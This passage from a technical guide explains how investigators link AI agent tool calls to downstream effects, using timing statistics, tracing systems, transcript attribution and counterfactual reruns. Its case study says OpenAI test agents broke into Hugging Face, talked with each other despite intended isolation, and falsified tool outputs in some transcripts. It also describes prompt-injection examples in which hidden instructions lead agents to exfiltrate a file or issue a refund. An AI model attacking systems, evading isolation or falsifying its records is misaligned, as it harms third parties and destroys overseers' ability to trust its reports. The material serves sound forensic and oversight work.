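A log entry that matches no request in the harness's records shouldn't be discarded. It may come from another program with the same permissions, someone using a stolen credential, or a tool call that the harness failed to record. If the harness recorded a request that isn't in the log, the request may never have arrived, the entry may be late, or the log may not cover that type of action. Repeating the action with a harmless file shows whether the log covers it.

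## Linking records that share no identifier

Identifiers often go missing even inside one company. In *Backstitch*, Dang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,133 services behind a large video platform and found that 673 lost a request's context in at least one place. The requests still succeeded, so the existing tests didn't catch the losses. An investigator may then have a record of what the agent did and a record of a later event, but no value that appears in both.

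Suppose an outside company runs the shop's loyalty scheme. The refund service notifies the company of every refund it accepts, and some minutes later the company takes back the points earned on the order. The agent called the refund tool at 14:00 on Monday, and the company's log shows that it removed 417 points from an account at 14:09. The shop's copy of the log has no order number, no customer name and no value from the refund service's request. The short gap is stronger evidence that the call led to the removal if the company rarely removes points for other reasons.

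### The chance of a coincidence

Say the company removes points for other reasons about once every 50 minutes, for instance because they have expired. That is a background rate, λ, of 0.02 events per minute. If these events occur at a steady average rate and independently of one another, the number in a window of w minutes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of random events, with a mean of λw. The chance of no event is e^(−λw), so the chance of at least one is:

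```
1 − e^(−λw)
```

For a window of 10 minutes, λw is 0.2, and the chance that a removal would have followed even if the agent had done nothing is about 18 per cent. For a window of a day, λw is 28.8 and a removal is almost certain.

In the formula, w is the width of the window, not the length of the delay. An effect that arrives twelve hours later can still be a good match if the investigator knows in advance when it should arrive. If the loyalty company handled all the shop's refunds at 02:00 and finished within five minutes, the window would be five minutes wide. At the same background rate, the chance of a coincidence would be about 10 per cent.

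The rate of background events has to be measured inside the window, though, and scheduled jobs concentrate background events there too. The shop's nightly job sends 180 payment requests in the minutes after 23:00. A payment at 23:02 almost certainly came from that job, but its time fits all 180 orders about equally well.

To estimate λ, the background rate of similar events, the investigator can count those that occurred at the same hour and on the same weekday when no agent was running. An average over the whole day would understate the rate on a busy afternoon. If no events occurred in T minutes, λ could still be as high as about 3/T (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). For example, after 1,000 minutes without an event, λ could be as high as 0.003 per minute, which would give a 3 per cent chance of a coincidence within 10 minutes.

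Choosing the window before looking at the log is also important, because someone who settles on a 10-minute window after seeing the removal at 14:09 will make the match look stronger than it is.

### How likely it is that the step was the cause

If the agent's refund had no effect on the loyalty points, there would still be an 18 per cent chance of seeing a removal. This differs from the chance that this particular removal was a coincidence, which also depends on how often refunds lead to removals.

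Suppose that any removal a refund causes comes within 10 minutes. If 50 of 100 refunds cause a removal, there are 50 genuine matches. About 9 of the other 50 refunds are followed by an unrelated removal in that time, so 50 of 59 matches, or 85 per cent, are genuine. If only 5 of the 100 refunds cause a removal, there are 5 genuine matches and about 17 coincidental ones, so only 23 per cent are genuine.

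Dang and colleagues inspected 1,088 outgoing calls for which the tracing system had recorded no earlier request. Only 15.6 per cent were the continuation of a user's request that had lost its context. Another 53.3 per cent either didn't come from a user's request or had been deliberately detached from one by developers. The rest mostly resulted from mismatched settings or lifetimes, though some came from helper programs. An investigator who assumed that every call without a parent belonged to some request would usually have been wrong.

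The researchers told the two groups apart by replaying requests to a service and comparing the calls it then made with those it makes when idle. An investigator can't recreate what happened last Monday, but the shop could use this method to find out whether its refunds ever lead to point removals.

Searching widely also produces false matches. If the investigator checks forty tool calls spread over a few weeks, each with a 10-minute window, an unrelated removal will follow about seven of them. Reporting only the most striking match would be misleading unless the report also mentions the thirty-three calls without a match and the rate of chance matches.

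### A rare match in content

The log entry contains one more fact, the 417 points, and order 4127 had earned exactly 417. If one in 500 of the other removals is for that number, the rate of background events that would match falls from 0.02 to 0.00004 per minute:

| Window | Chance of an unrelated removal | Chance of an unrelated removal of 417 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 18% | 0.04% |
| 1 hour | 70% | 0.24% |
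| 1 day | Almost 100% | 5.6% |
| 1 week | Almost 100% | 33% |

With a day-long window, a match in time is useless on its own but fairly good evidence when the number matches too. If the records shared a unique identifier, the window would hardly matter, because very few unrelated events could contain that identifier by accident.

The figure of one in 500 has to come from real data, because some values are much more common than others. Removals of 500 points may be common if the scheme gives every new member 500 points. Likewise, many emails contain the sentence "Your refund has been approved", while an unusual phrase from the agent's note to the customer may occur only once.

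Allowing for small differences makes chance matches more common. Suppose the company rounds points in a way the shop doesn't fully understand, so the investigator accepts anything from 410 to 424. If all 15 values are equally common, 3 per cent of unrelated removals would match, and the chance of a coincidental match within a day rises from 5.6 to 58 per cent.

An investigator can multiply the rarities of two matching values only if the values are independent. If customers earn five points for every euro they spend, an order's price determines its points, so checking the points as well as the price adds no evidence. Checking the customer's postcode would add evidence, because it has little to do with the price.

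A rare value also can't rule out another event with the same source. If a member of staff had refunded order 4127 at 14:05, the company would have removed 417 points for that refund too. The formula covers only accidental matches, so to rule out events like this one, the investigator has to find out who else handled the order that day.

### Reconstructing request paths from timing

The same reasoning can run automatically over thousands of requests. A busy service handles many requests at once, so each request it sends has several possible causes. *TraceWeaver* (Ashok, Harsh and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that infers the likely cause from timing, for programs that people cannot or do not want to modify. It uses the start and end times of requests at each service and the order in which the service normally calls others. It gets this order from a test environment, where it can send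 one request at a time.

Suppose three requests reach a service at 0, 10 and 12 milliseconds, and the service makes three calls to a fraud checker at 5, 14 and 18 milliseconds. In simplified form, the method goes like this:

1. It excludes impossible pairs. Only the first request had arrived by 5 milliseconds, so the first call belongs to it. A call must also finish before the service answers the request that caused it.
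2. It estimates the usual delay. The average delay equals the average time of the calls minus the average time of the requests, whichever call belongs to which request. Here it is 5 milliseconds.
3. It scores the remaining pairings. If the second and third calls are in the same order as the requests, the delays are 4 and 6 milliseconds. If they are swapped, the delays are 8 and 2, which fits less well.
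4. It chooses the best pairing for a whole batch of requests together, so that no call has two causes. It then uses the result to improve the estimate of the delays and repeats the process.

On benchmark applications, this method reconstructed 93 per cent of traces correctly, compared with 70 per cent for the best earlier method. On data from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, accuracy ranged from 80 to 99 per cent. Alibaba had kept only 0.5 per cent of its traces, which made the pairing unrealistically easy, so the researchers moved the requests closer together in time to imitate a heavier load. Accuracy falls as the load rises, because each call then has more possible causes. The system calculates a confidence score for each service, which on the Alibaba data was a good guide to where the errors were (its correlation with accuracy was 0.89).

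Ashok and colleagues mainly want to find slow services and compare software versions, where a few wrong traces among thousands make little difference. Someone tracing one particular refund back to the request that led to it can't average the errors out. At 93 per cent accuracy, about one reconstructed trace in fourteen is wrong, and the error rate is higher at busy times. For a single refund, it may be better to have the system list the five most likely candidates for each request and look for other evidence that separates them.

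Delayed effects cause a more basic problem because the method assumes that a service answers a request only after all the calls it made for that request have finished. The refund service answers "accepted" at 14:00 and the worker approves the order at 14:40, so the first stage would exclude the true pair as impossible.

### Observation from the operating system

An investigator can match records by network details as well as by time and content. Each connection has two addresses, two port numbers and an amount of data, which both ends can record even if encryption hides the contents. An address often doesn't identify a single machine, though. If all the shop's machines share one public address, the payment provider's log identifies the shop but not the machine. The shop's router log could identify the machine if it recorded which one was using which port at the time.

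Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Network-Centric Distributed Tracing with DeepFlow*, collect such data inside the operating system's kernel, using the eBPF technique described earlier. DeepFlow monitors ten system calls with which programs send and receive data, so developers don't have to change their code. It makes two kinds of link:

- **Inside a program.** If a thread receives a request and then sends one, DeepFlow treats the second as a result of the first.
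- **Between machines.** TCP, the protocol that carries most web requests, numbers the data it sends. Ordinary forwarding by the network leaves those numbers unchanged, so both machines record the same number for the same message.

DeepFlow pairs a request with its response by searching the same 60-second slot and the ones next to it. A central server handles responses that come later. In the researchers' tests, the overhead was at most 7 per cent. By the time of the paper, DeepFlow had been in production for two years and had helped more than 26 companies find performance faults.

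The rule for threads fails when a program passes work from one thread to another, or when one thread switches between several requests. For some common proxies, DeepFlow instead uses a request identifier that the proxy generates. In tests by Ashok and colleagues, a method based on the thread rule was about 80 per cent accurate under light load and became much less accurate as the load rose. The tests were somewhat harsh on the method, because the researchers lacked the real thread identifiers for several applications and treated all requests as if one thread had handled them. But *FlowScope*, which presents a newer tracing system, also reports that current tools of this kind often produce distorted traces when programs work asynchronously.

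Shen and colleagues state that DeepFlow can't handle message queues. For the refund, DeepFlow could link the agent's tool call to the refund service and the refund service to the queue, but the worker's connection to the queue 40 minutes later would start a separate trace.

*AgentSight* uses the same kernel technique to link a model's response to what the agent's machine does next. It combines three signals:

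- **Process tree.** The tool records which process started which, so it can follow a command back to the agent through several layers of scripts.
- **Time.** It looks for actions in a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the response.
- **Arguments.** It checks whether a file name, web address or command from the response reappears in a system call.

Time isn't enough here, even with such a narrow window. If other programs on the machine write 20 files a minute, the coincidence formula gives about a 15 per cent chance that a half-second window contains an unrelated write. Checking the process tree rules out writes by other programs. That leaves the agent's own actions, including those of commands that earlier steps left running, and the arguments can help to separate these.

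In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. The tool reduced 521 recorded events to 37 that covered the whole sequence, from fetching the page to sending the file. A second language model then read the 37 events and identified the attack. Monitoring slowed the agent by an average of 2.9 per cent across three programming tasks. The paper evaluates the links through case studies and gives no error rate, so it is unclear how often the tool would connect an action to the wrong response.

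All three signals can fail for delayed work on the same machine. If the agent schedules a script for 02:00, the system's scheduler starts it, so the script isn't a descendant of the agent's process. It also runs hours after the time window has closed. A file name might still match, but only if the tool was also recording the scheduler's processes. An investigator would do better to search the agent's earlier commands for the one that scheduled the script.

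### Language models that search the agent's history

Sometimes the link an investigator needs is inside the agent's own transcript. After tracing the refund to step 7, they may want to know which earlier message that step was based on. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* that the answer depends on the question. "Which rule did the agent apply?" might lead to the return policy in the prompt, while "Where did the order number come from?" would lead to the customer's first message, so a method that looks for the single most important earlier message can't answer both.

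The researchers built a benchmark of 1,396 such questions about recorded agent runs. The questions are about the policy behind an action, the origin of a value, or the source of a failure or unsafe behaviour. Each question has one correct source step. Two reviewers checked these answers and agreed on 97.2 per cent of the questions they both examined.

The system doesn't need access to the model that acted. It gives the transcript to three small models that anyone can download and run. Each chooses between the real action and an alternative without the detail in question, such as a refund with no particular order number. For each model, the system ranks the steps by how strongly each part of the transcript affects this choice and how closely that part relates to the question. If all three rankings put the same step first, the system selects that step. Otherwise, another language model chooses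 from the top candidates.

The complete system found the correct source 64.5 per cent of the time, compared with 60.4 per cent for the best large commercial model tested. That is too low for an investigator to accept an answer without checking it, so the system is more useful for shortening the search. The best small model ranked the correct step first only 57 per cent of the time, but ranked it in the top five 87 per cent of the time. In a transcript with dozens of steps, five are few enough to read closely or to test by rerunning the agent without them.

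Liu and colleagues define the method's answer as the basis for an action in the visible history, which they distinguish from what caused the action inside the model. For example, the order number may appear in both the customer's first message and a tool result in step 5, and the model could have copied it from either. The method also uses only the transcript, so it can help explain why the agent called the refund tool but not what the call led to.

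### Which methods reach an outside effect

| Method | What it observes | Where the trail ends |
|---|---|---|
| TraceWeaver | Times of requests and responses at each service | At a service that answers before the work is finished, or that nobody monitors |
| DeepFlow | Network activity on every machine where it is installed | At a message queue, or where a request leaves for another company |
| AgentSight | Model traffic, processes and files on the agent's machine | Where a request leaves that machine |
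| Query-conditioned attribution | The agent's transcript | At the tool call |
| Comparing records by time and content | Any two records | At an event that nobody recorded, or whose record the other party won't share |

The first four can't reach the loyalty company, because the shop can't install anything there and the agent's transcript ends at the tool call. They can narrow down which request left the shop and when. The last step requires the company's own log, so the company must keep one and be willing to share it.

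### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For about a week afterwards, neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Hugging Face had evidence of the effects and OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, but the two sets of records shared no identifier.

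| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 9–13 July | The intrusion takes place | The test runs |
| 16 July | Announces an intrusion by AI agents | |
| 17 July | | Contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | | Receives an alert about the test and sees no connection with the intrusion |
| 20 July | Replies that it has already replaced two of the credentials | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and reports them |

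Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes what an intruder did, but the company could not tell which model was behind it. Hugging Face used language models to put more than 17,000 logged events in order and separate real effects from decoys. Decoys are a particular danger when matching records by time and content, because an intruder can create events that look like the effects an investigator expects. The company first tried commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked the attack commands in the log. It switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

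Hugging Face later published a detailed timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length. The company recovered about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. Its main source was the agents' logs on an outside sandbox, a rented environment for running code that the agents had used as a base. Hugging Face retrieved some of these logs while stopping the intrusion, then matched the actions in them to its own records from the machines that process datasets and from its API.

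That comparison used two partly independent accounts of the same events. The agents had full control of the outside sandbox and could have altered its logs, so an entry that also appears in Hugging Face's own records is much better evidence than one that doesn't. Many entries probably had no counterpart, because a failed action may leave no effect to match, and Hugging Face said most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune (2026).

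Time alone would have been a poor guide to which action caused a given change in Hugging Face's systems. The agents performed an average of 2.7 actions per minute over about 108 hours, so any change would have had about 27 candidate actions in the preceding 10 minutes, and more at busy times. Matching changes to actions therefore had to rely mostly on the commands and their contents.

#### How the companies found the connection

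The 19 July alert concerned unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, nothing yet suggested a connection to the intrusion Hugging Face had announced three days earlier. The next day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could revoke the credentials. Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion.

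A credential is a long random value, so two investigations would almost never find the same one by chance. They could still find it through a common source, like the two refunds of order 4127. Some of the Hugging Face credentials the agents used were publicly exposed on the internet, so a different intruder might have found them too. OpenAI's report is suitably cautious and treats the two credentials as a sign that the companies may have been investigating the same incident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes the reply more simply as the moment when OpenAI realised that they were.

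Two further matches made another explanation unlikely. Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers and the same storage account where OpenAI had found the credentials. The server name is particularly helpful because it points to OpenAI rather than just to an intruder with the same stolen data.

These values linked the two companies' records because both companies had preserved them and one asked the other about them, although none was meant to be a correlation identifier. OpenAI had already contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but it asked about its own data as a customer and had no credentials to compare yet. An investigator who suspects a link with another organisation could therefore begin by exchanging lists of such values, or hashes of them if they are secret.

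#### From the incident to individual agents

The credentials connected Hugging Face's intrusion to OpenAI's test, but identifying the agents involved required OpenAI's transcripts. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on a shared message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

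Because the agents exchanged credentials on this board, a stolen credential in Hugging Face's logs could link an action to the group but often not to one agent. This is the shared-account problem from audit logs, with hundreds of possible users. Identifying which model took an action was difficult for the same reason. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. That estimate depends on evidence from OpenAI's side.

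The transcripts were not fully reliable. Wijk and colleagues examined roughly 1,300 and found that agents had falsified passages in about 7 per cent of them, so that the recorded output of a tool call was not the real one. The falsifications they found were small. Greenblatt describes them as easily noticed tests, and adds that the investigators saw no agent succeed in changing the original records from which the transcripts came. However, the investigators may have missed more careful falsifications.

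When attributing an effect, an investigator can't rely on a tool result in a transcript alone to show what a command did. If the command reached Hugging Face, the investigator can check the result against the company's own log. If it failed or stayed inside the test environment, the investigator needs a record made where the agent couldn't alter it.

The investigation had other limits that affect matching. A small fraction of the agents' messages and activity was missing from the data. The investigators had to reconstruct the timestamps, which may contain small errors. At Hugging Face's average of 2.7 actions per minute, an uncertainty of one minute either way would add about five candidate actions for every effect. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which the investigators describe as often unreliable.

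Matching an entry in Hugging Face's log to one agent's tool call, even with certainty, would only partly explain the request. One agent coordinated much of the work on the message board and assigned tasks to others, who passed some of them on. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had received an assignment that originated with this coordinator. The step that sent a request to Hugging Face and the step that led the agent to send it may have been in different runs.

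## Testing whether a link is right and how many effects were missed

Suppose every record from Monday and Tuesday has survived, and the records link the payment for order 4127 back through the nightly job, the worker and the queue to `call_7a`. This chain shows that step 7 could have influenced the payment, but it doesn't show that it did.

### Possible influence and actual cause

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined a relation called "happened before" for programs that communicate by messages. Event a happened before event b if any of these holds:

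1. Both occur in the same process, and a comes first.
2. a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt.
3. a happened before some other event that happened before b.

The rules don't use clock times, so they still apply if the worker's clock runs two seconds behind the harness's. Lamport interprets "a happened before b" to mean that a could have affected b. If neither event happened before the other, neither can have affected the other.

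Parent spans and span links mostly record messages of this kind, and a row that one program writes and another reads works like a message too. So the chain proves that step 7 happened before the payment, but so did steps 1 to 6 and the requests for the other 49 refunds in the worker's batch.

The relation is better at ruling causes out. Step 8's reply to the customer went out at 14:00:09, well before the approval at 14:40, but it can't have caused the approval if no message led from the reply to the worker. This only works if the records cover every channel. No tracing library records the channel that forms when a customer reads the reply and then clicks something on the shop's website.

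An effect can also depend on something that didn't happen. Suppose that in step 5 the agent considered placing a fraud hold on order 4127 and decided against it. The payment depends on that decision, but no message carries it. In *LDX*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2016) describe a similar gap inside single programs, where a value can reveal a secret because an instruction did not run. They define causes counterfactually, so that e depends on c if e would not have happened without c, and argue that following recorded dependencies only approximates this. Their tool runs a second copy alongside a program, changes an input in the copy and compares the outputs. Two existing tools that follow dependencies found only 31 and 20 per cent of the information leaks and attacks that this comparison found.

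### Three refunds with similar traces

Lawyers use the but-for test to check whether an effect would have happened anyway. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) examines cases where the simple form of the test fails. Three variations on the refund show how it can fail.

In one case, the customer also requests a refund on the shop's website at 14:05. The worker handles the agent's message first and approves the order, then skips the customer's message because the order is already approved.

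In another case, the agent calls the refund tool in step 7 and again in step 9. The shop stores each approval in its own row, and the nightly job makes one payment for each order with at least one approval.

In the last case, order 4127 has a fraud hold. The agent deletes the hold in step 5 and requests the refund in step 7. The nightly job pays only approved orders without a hold.

| Possible causes | Block the first | Block the second | Block both |
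|---|---|---|---|
| Step 7 and the customer's own request | Paid | Paid | Not paid |
| Steps 7 and 9, each sufficient | Paid | Paid | Not paid |
| Steps 5 and 7, only jointly sufficient | Not paid | Not paid | Not paid |

If the effect needed both steps, each one passes the but-for test and the investigator should report both. If either step was enough to cause the effect, blocking just one doesn't prevent it, so neither passes, and someone who blocked only step 7 might wrongly clear the agent. When steps did the same thing, the investigator therefore needs to block them together as well as separately.

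The first two rows of the table are identical, so reruns can't distinguish them, but the trace can. The worker's records show that the agent's message changed the order and the customer's message changed nothing. In Halpern's matching example, two children throw rocks at a bottle and the first rock to arrive breaks it. His revised test lets an investigator hold fixed facts from the actual event, such as the second rock missing the bottle. If the investigator holds fixed that the customer's message changed nothing, blocking step 7 leaves the order unpaid. A fair report would say that the agent's call produced this payment, which matters for judging the agent, and that the customer would have received the money anyway, which matters for estimating the loss.

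Some methods turn these results into scores, which are easy to misread. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) measures responsibility, in simple cases like these, as 1 divided by the number of events that would have to change together to prevent the effect. If step 7 or step 9 alone is enough to cause the effect, each scores a half, because both would have to change. If the effect needs both step 5 and step 7, each scores 1, because changing either one prevents it. Shapley values, another common measure, average a step's contribution over every combination of the other steps. They would give each step a half in both situations, so a report that includes such a score has to name the measure.

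### Repeating the run with a step blocked

The stronger test repeats the run from the same saved state, with and without the step:

1. Restore the files, running programs, databases and conversation as they were just before step 7.
2. Run forward several times without changing anything.
3. Restore the same state and run forward several times with step 7 blocked or replaced.
4. Compare the effects of the two groups, using the same observation window for both.

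The unchanged reruns are necessary because the original run is only one sample of what the agent might do. How the testers change the step determines which question they answer:

| Change | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Drop the refund request but return the recorded answer, "accepted" | Did this call produce the payment? |
| Refuse the call and let the agent continue | Would a safeguard at this point have prevented the payment? |
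| Ask the model for step 7 again | How much depended on this particular response? |
| Correct the policy summary from step 3 | Did the wrong summary lead to the refund? |

The first change may not require running a model. The harness can replay the recorded tool calls with one left out, as long as no later call depends on that call's real result. This removes the model's randomness from the comparison and takes the least compute of any way to check a link between a tool call and a downstream effect.

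For the other changes, the model has to continue from the altered point. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) surveys several methods that do this. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) uses an example similar to the shop's, in which a hidden instruction in a message leads a support agent to look up an order, decide on a refund and issue it. Blocking the call that issued the refund would prevent the payment, but the agent had decided on the refund at an earlier step. Shah's tool resamples each step from the same model, keeping everything before it fixed, and measures how often the bad outcome still occurs.

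When you redraw an early step, the model also redraws everything after it, which can change the outcome on its own. Suppose the agent issues the refund in 70 per cent of runs, and only step 7 decides whether it does. If you redraw step 2, the refund will then be missing from 30 per cent of reruns, even if step 2 only greeted the customer. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which redrawing still changes the outcome.

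When steps matter only jointly, testing each one separately counts the same effect twice, so the tool also calculates Shapley values. In an artificial three-step run where two steps were jointly responsible, it assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to those two and about 0 to the third. The values summed to 0.909, compared with the correct total of 0.91. This is a good check of the arithmetic, but real agent runs are longer and messier.

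### How many reruns are enough

A single rerun in which no refund occurs proves little, because the agent might have behaved differently anyway. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents. Results varied even at temperature 0, a setting that should make a model always choose its most likely next token (a word or part of one). Pairs of runs typically diverged within the first 1 per cent of their text. In one pair, the first 93 tokens were identical, then one run continued with "Let me search" and failed the task, while the other continued with "Let me check" and solved it.

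Suppose the refund occurs in 14 of 20 unchanged reruns and in 3 of 20 reruns where the harness refuses the call in step 7. In those three, the agent finds another way to issue the refund. The difference is 55 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 25 to 73. The step clearly matters, but the size of its effect is uncertain. With only five reruns in each group, the interval would reach zero even if the refund occurred in four unchanged reruns and only one with the call refused.

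The comparison for step 7 concerns one task, whereas each of Bjarnason and colleagues' runs covers 500. Their calculation that about nine runs per agent are enough to detect an improvement of 2 points therefore doesn't apply here.

Some situations need fewer reruns than others. *ContractBench* (2026) uses a simulated clock and fixed random seeds, so any remaining variation comes from the agent. Eight of its tasks account for most of that variation, and the other 25 give nearly the same result every time. Rerunning the agent a few times without changing anything will usually show whether the disputed refund happens consistently.

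The comparison should be between effects, because the steps in the original run and the rerun soon stop corresponding after the change. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers removed a web agent's chosen action and reran the agent. Its next choice matched the original run's in only about a quarter of cases. Step 9 in a rerun of the refund may therefore have nothing to do with the original step 9.

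### When a rerun is unsafe or impossible

Returning an agent to a saved state doesn't undo what it has done to outside systems. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) returned an agent to a state saved just before it paid through a simulated bank. The agent paid again in all 10 trials, because it generated a new reference number each time and the bank treated the repeated request as a new payment. If the shop ran its 20 unchanged reruns against the live payment provider, it might well send 14 more refunds.

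Even local state is hard to restore. *DeltaBox* (2026) explains that files and process memory have to be restored together, because otherwise a running program may still have file contents in memory that no longer exist. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also covers remote services. Their system records an action that would undo each remote change and rejects requests that it can't undo. The prototype does this for database statements and adds only 1 to 3 per cent to task time.

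That system deliberately leaves the agent's memory of earlier attempts in the conversation. This helps the agent recover from mistakes but would make the reruns differ from the original, so testers have to restore the conversation too. The system also can't run two branches side by side against a remote service that doesn't support branches itself, so testers have to do those reruns one after another.

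The usual substitute for the payment provider is its test mode or a stub, a small program that records each request and returns a plausible answer. The comparison with a stub shows whether the payment request would have gone out, but not what the provider would have done with it.

A model can also predict the outcome of changing a step. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) try up to three replacements for a step and hold it responsible if any of them turns failure into success. When they can't rerun the later steps, they use a model's prediction of the result. Of the 555 failed runs they count as repaired, 354 come from benchmarks where they relied on prediction. These predictions are useful for choosing which step to rerun, but they are weaker evidence than a rerun.

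Past events that involved people can't be repeated, but the shop can look for similar cases that differ in that step. Suppose 80 other customers returned goods late that month, nobody requested refunds for them, and no refunds were paid. A payment without step 7 would then have been unusual. This evidence is also weaker than a rerun, because the orders may differ in other ways.

### Grades of evidence

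The evidence for a link can range from two nearby timestamps to a full comparison, and a report's wording should reflect how strong the evidence is. The table lists the types of evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What one can report | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A match in time | The payment followed step 7 within the usual delay | Whether the two are connected |
| A match in time and in a rare value | The payment probably came from this refund, with the chance of a coincidence stated | Whether someone else acted on the same order |
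| An identifier for the run | The payment came from this run | Which step it came from |
| An unbroken identifier chain to a tool call | The shop's records trace the payment to step 7 | Whether an identifier is forged, old or overwritten |
| The same chain, confirmed by the affected service | Step 7 led to a payment that the provider made | Whether it would have happened anyway |
| The confirmed chain and a blocked-step comparison | Step 7 caused the payment, with the number of reruns and their results | Whether the reruns matched the original conditions |

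A causal chain is only as reliable as its least certain link. For example, if identifiers connect step 7 to the worker and the nightly job to the provider, but only timing connects the worker to the job, the whole chain depends on that match.

Confirmation has to come from something the provider observed itself, such as the amount, the time or the credentials used to make the request. Finding `call_7a` in the provider's records isn't independent evidence of the payment's origin, because the shop put it there.

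A comparison can also show an effect without any identifier chain. Suppose the shop refunds 20 test orders and leaves 20 others alone, and loyalty points disappear only for the refunded ones. This shows that refunds cause point removals in general, but it doesn't prove that the refund in step 7 caused the removal at 14:09. Halpern similarly distinguishes a general claim, such as that smoking causes cancer, from a claim about one person's illness. The general result makes a match in time and content much more convincing for a single event, but the report should still describe the result and the match separately.

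### Measuring a tracing set-up with planted effects

To measure how many effects a tracing set-up misses, testers need effects whose cause they already know. They can plant these by making tool calls, with or without a model, and keeping the list of calls where the tracing software can't read it. They also need to find each planted effect without relying on the trace, for instance through a marker in its content. The tracing software shouldn't use that marker, or the test will make it look better than it is.

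The test should plant effects during normal traffic and include retries and redelivered messages. Planting one effect at a time on a quiet system is too easy, because a worker with only one message can't confuse it with another. Staff should also make some changes themselves, as controls that the set-up shouldn't link to any agent.

Two figures describe the result:

```
share linked   =  planted effects linked to the right tool call
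                  / all planted effects

share correct  =  correct links / all links made
```

Here is an invented result for 200 planted effects:

| Path | Planted | Right call | Wrong call | No link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct database write | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Queue and worker | 50 | 46 | 3 | 1 |
| Nightly job | 40 | 33 | 4 | 3 |
| Provider's webhook | 30 | 24 | 1 | 5 |
| Shell script | 20 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
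| **Total** | **200** | **172** | **10** | **18** |

The set-up correctly linked 172 of the 200 planted effects (a share linked of 86 per cent). It made 182 links to planted effects in total, so the share correct is 94.5 per cent.

That second figure leaves out the controls. Suppose staff made 50 changes during the test and the set-up wrongly linked 4 of them to an agent. The share of links that are correct would fall slightly, to 172 out of 186, or 92.5 per cent. But in a shop where staff make ten times as many changes as agents, the same error rate would produce 160 false links for every 200 agent effects, and only about half of all links would be correct. Testers should therefore report the error rate for controls separately.

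The average of 86 per cent also combines very different results for different paths. For shell scripts the share linked is 45 per cent, and with only 20 trials the true figure could be from about 26 to 66 per cent. If a coding agent made four-fifths of its changes through scripts and the rest by direct writes, the set-up would link only about 56 per cent of them correctly.

With both figures, the shop can estimate how many real effects it has missed. If the set-up makes 465 links in a month and 92.5 per cent are correct, it has linked about 430 effects correctly. If those are 86 per cent of the real effects, there were about 500 in total, and about 70 have no link or a wrong one. The estimate is only good if the month's mix of paths and of staff changes resembles the test's.

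#### No misses in 60 trials

The set-up found all 60 direct writes, but its miss rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons the rule for calculating this limit. If a complication hasn't occurred in n operations, and n is above 30, its rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The 3/T for background events is the same kind of limit.

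The rule is easy to check. If the true miss rate were 5 per cent, the chance of 60 trials in a row without a miss would be 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 4.6 per cent. That result would be very unlikely if the rate were much above 5 per cent, but would occur about 30 per cent of the time if the rate were 2 per cent. To lower the upper limit on the miss rate to 1 per cent, the testers would need about 300 trials without a miss.

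The calculation assumes independent trials, but sixty identical writes on one afternoon may all succeed because of a condition that doesn't hold at night. It also covers only the kinds of effect that the testers planted. If they didn't think to plant a file that another program collects a week later, the test provides no information about such files. When an investigation or audit log reveals a new kind of effect, the testers should add it to the set they plant.

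#### Losses over several hops

A set-up can lose many links even if each part of it works well. The payment's identifier passes through five hops: from the harness to the tool server, on to the refund service, through the queue to the worker, through the stored row to the nightly job, and to the payment provider and back. If each hop keeps the identifier 95 per cent of the time and failures are independent, the share that survives all five is:

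```
0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.77
```

Nearly a quarter of the payments would then have a broken chain. To keep the chain intact for 95 per cent of payments, each hop would have to preserve about 99 per cent of the links.

Identifier losses at different hops may not be independent. With five hops that each lose the identifier on 5 per cent of requests, 95 per cent of requests arrive with it intact if the same unusual requests fail at every hop. That share drops to 75 per cent if no request fails at more than one hop. Planting effects along the whole path measures this share directly, and recording the identifier after each hop shows where repairs are needed.

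### Choosing the observation window

All these figures depend on how long the testers watch, so the window should follow from how the system works.

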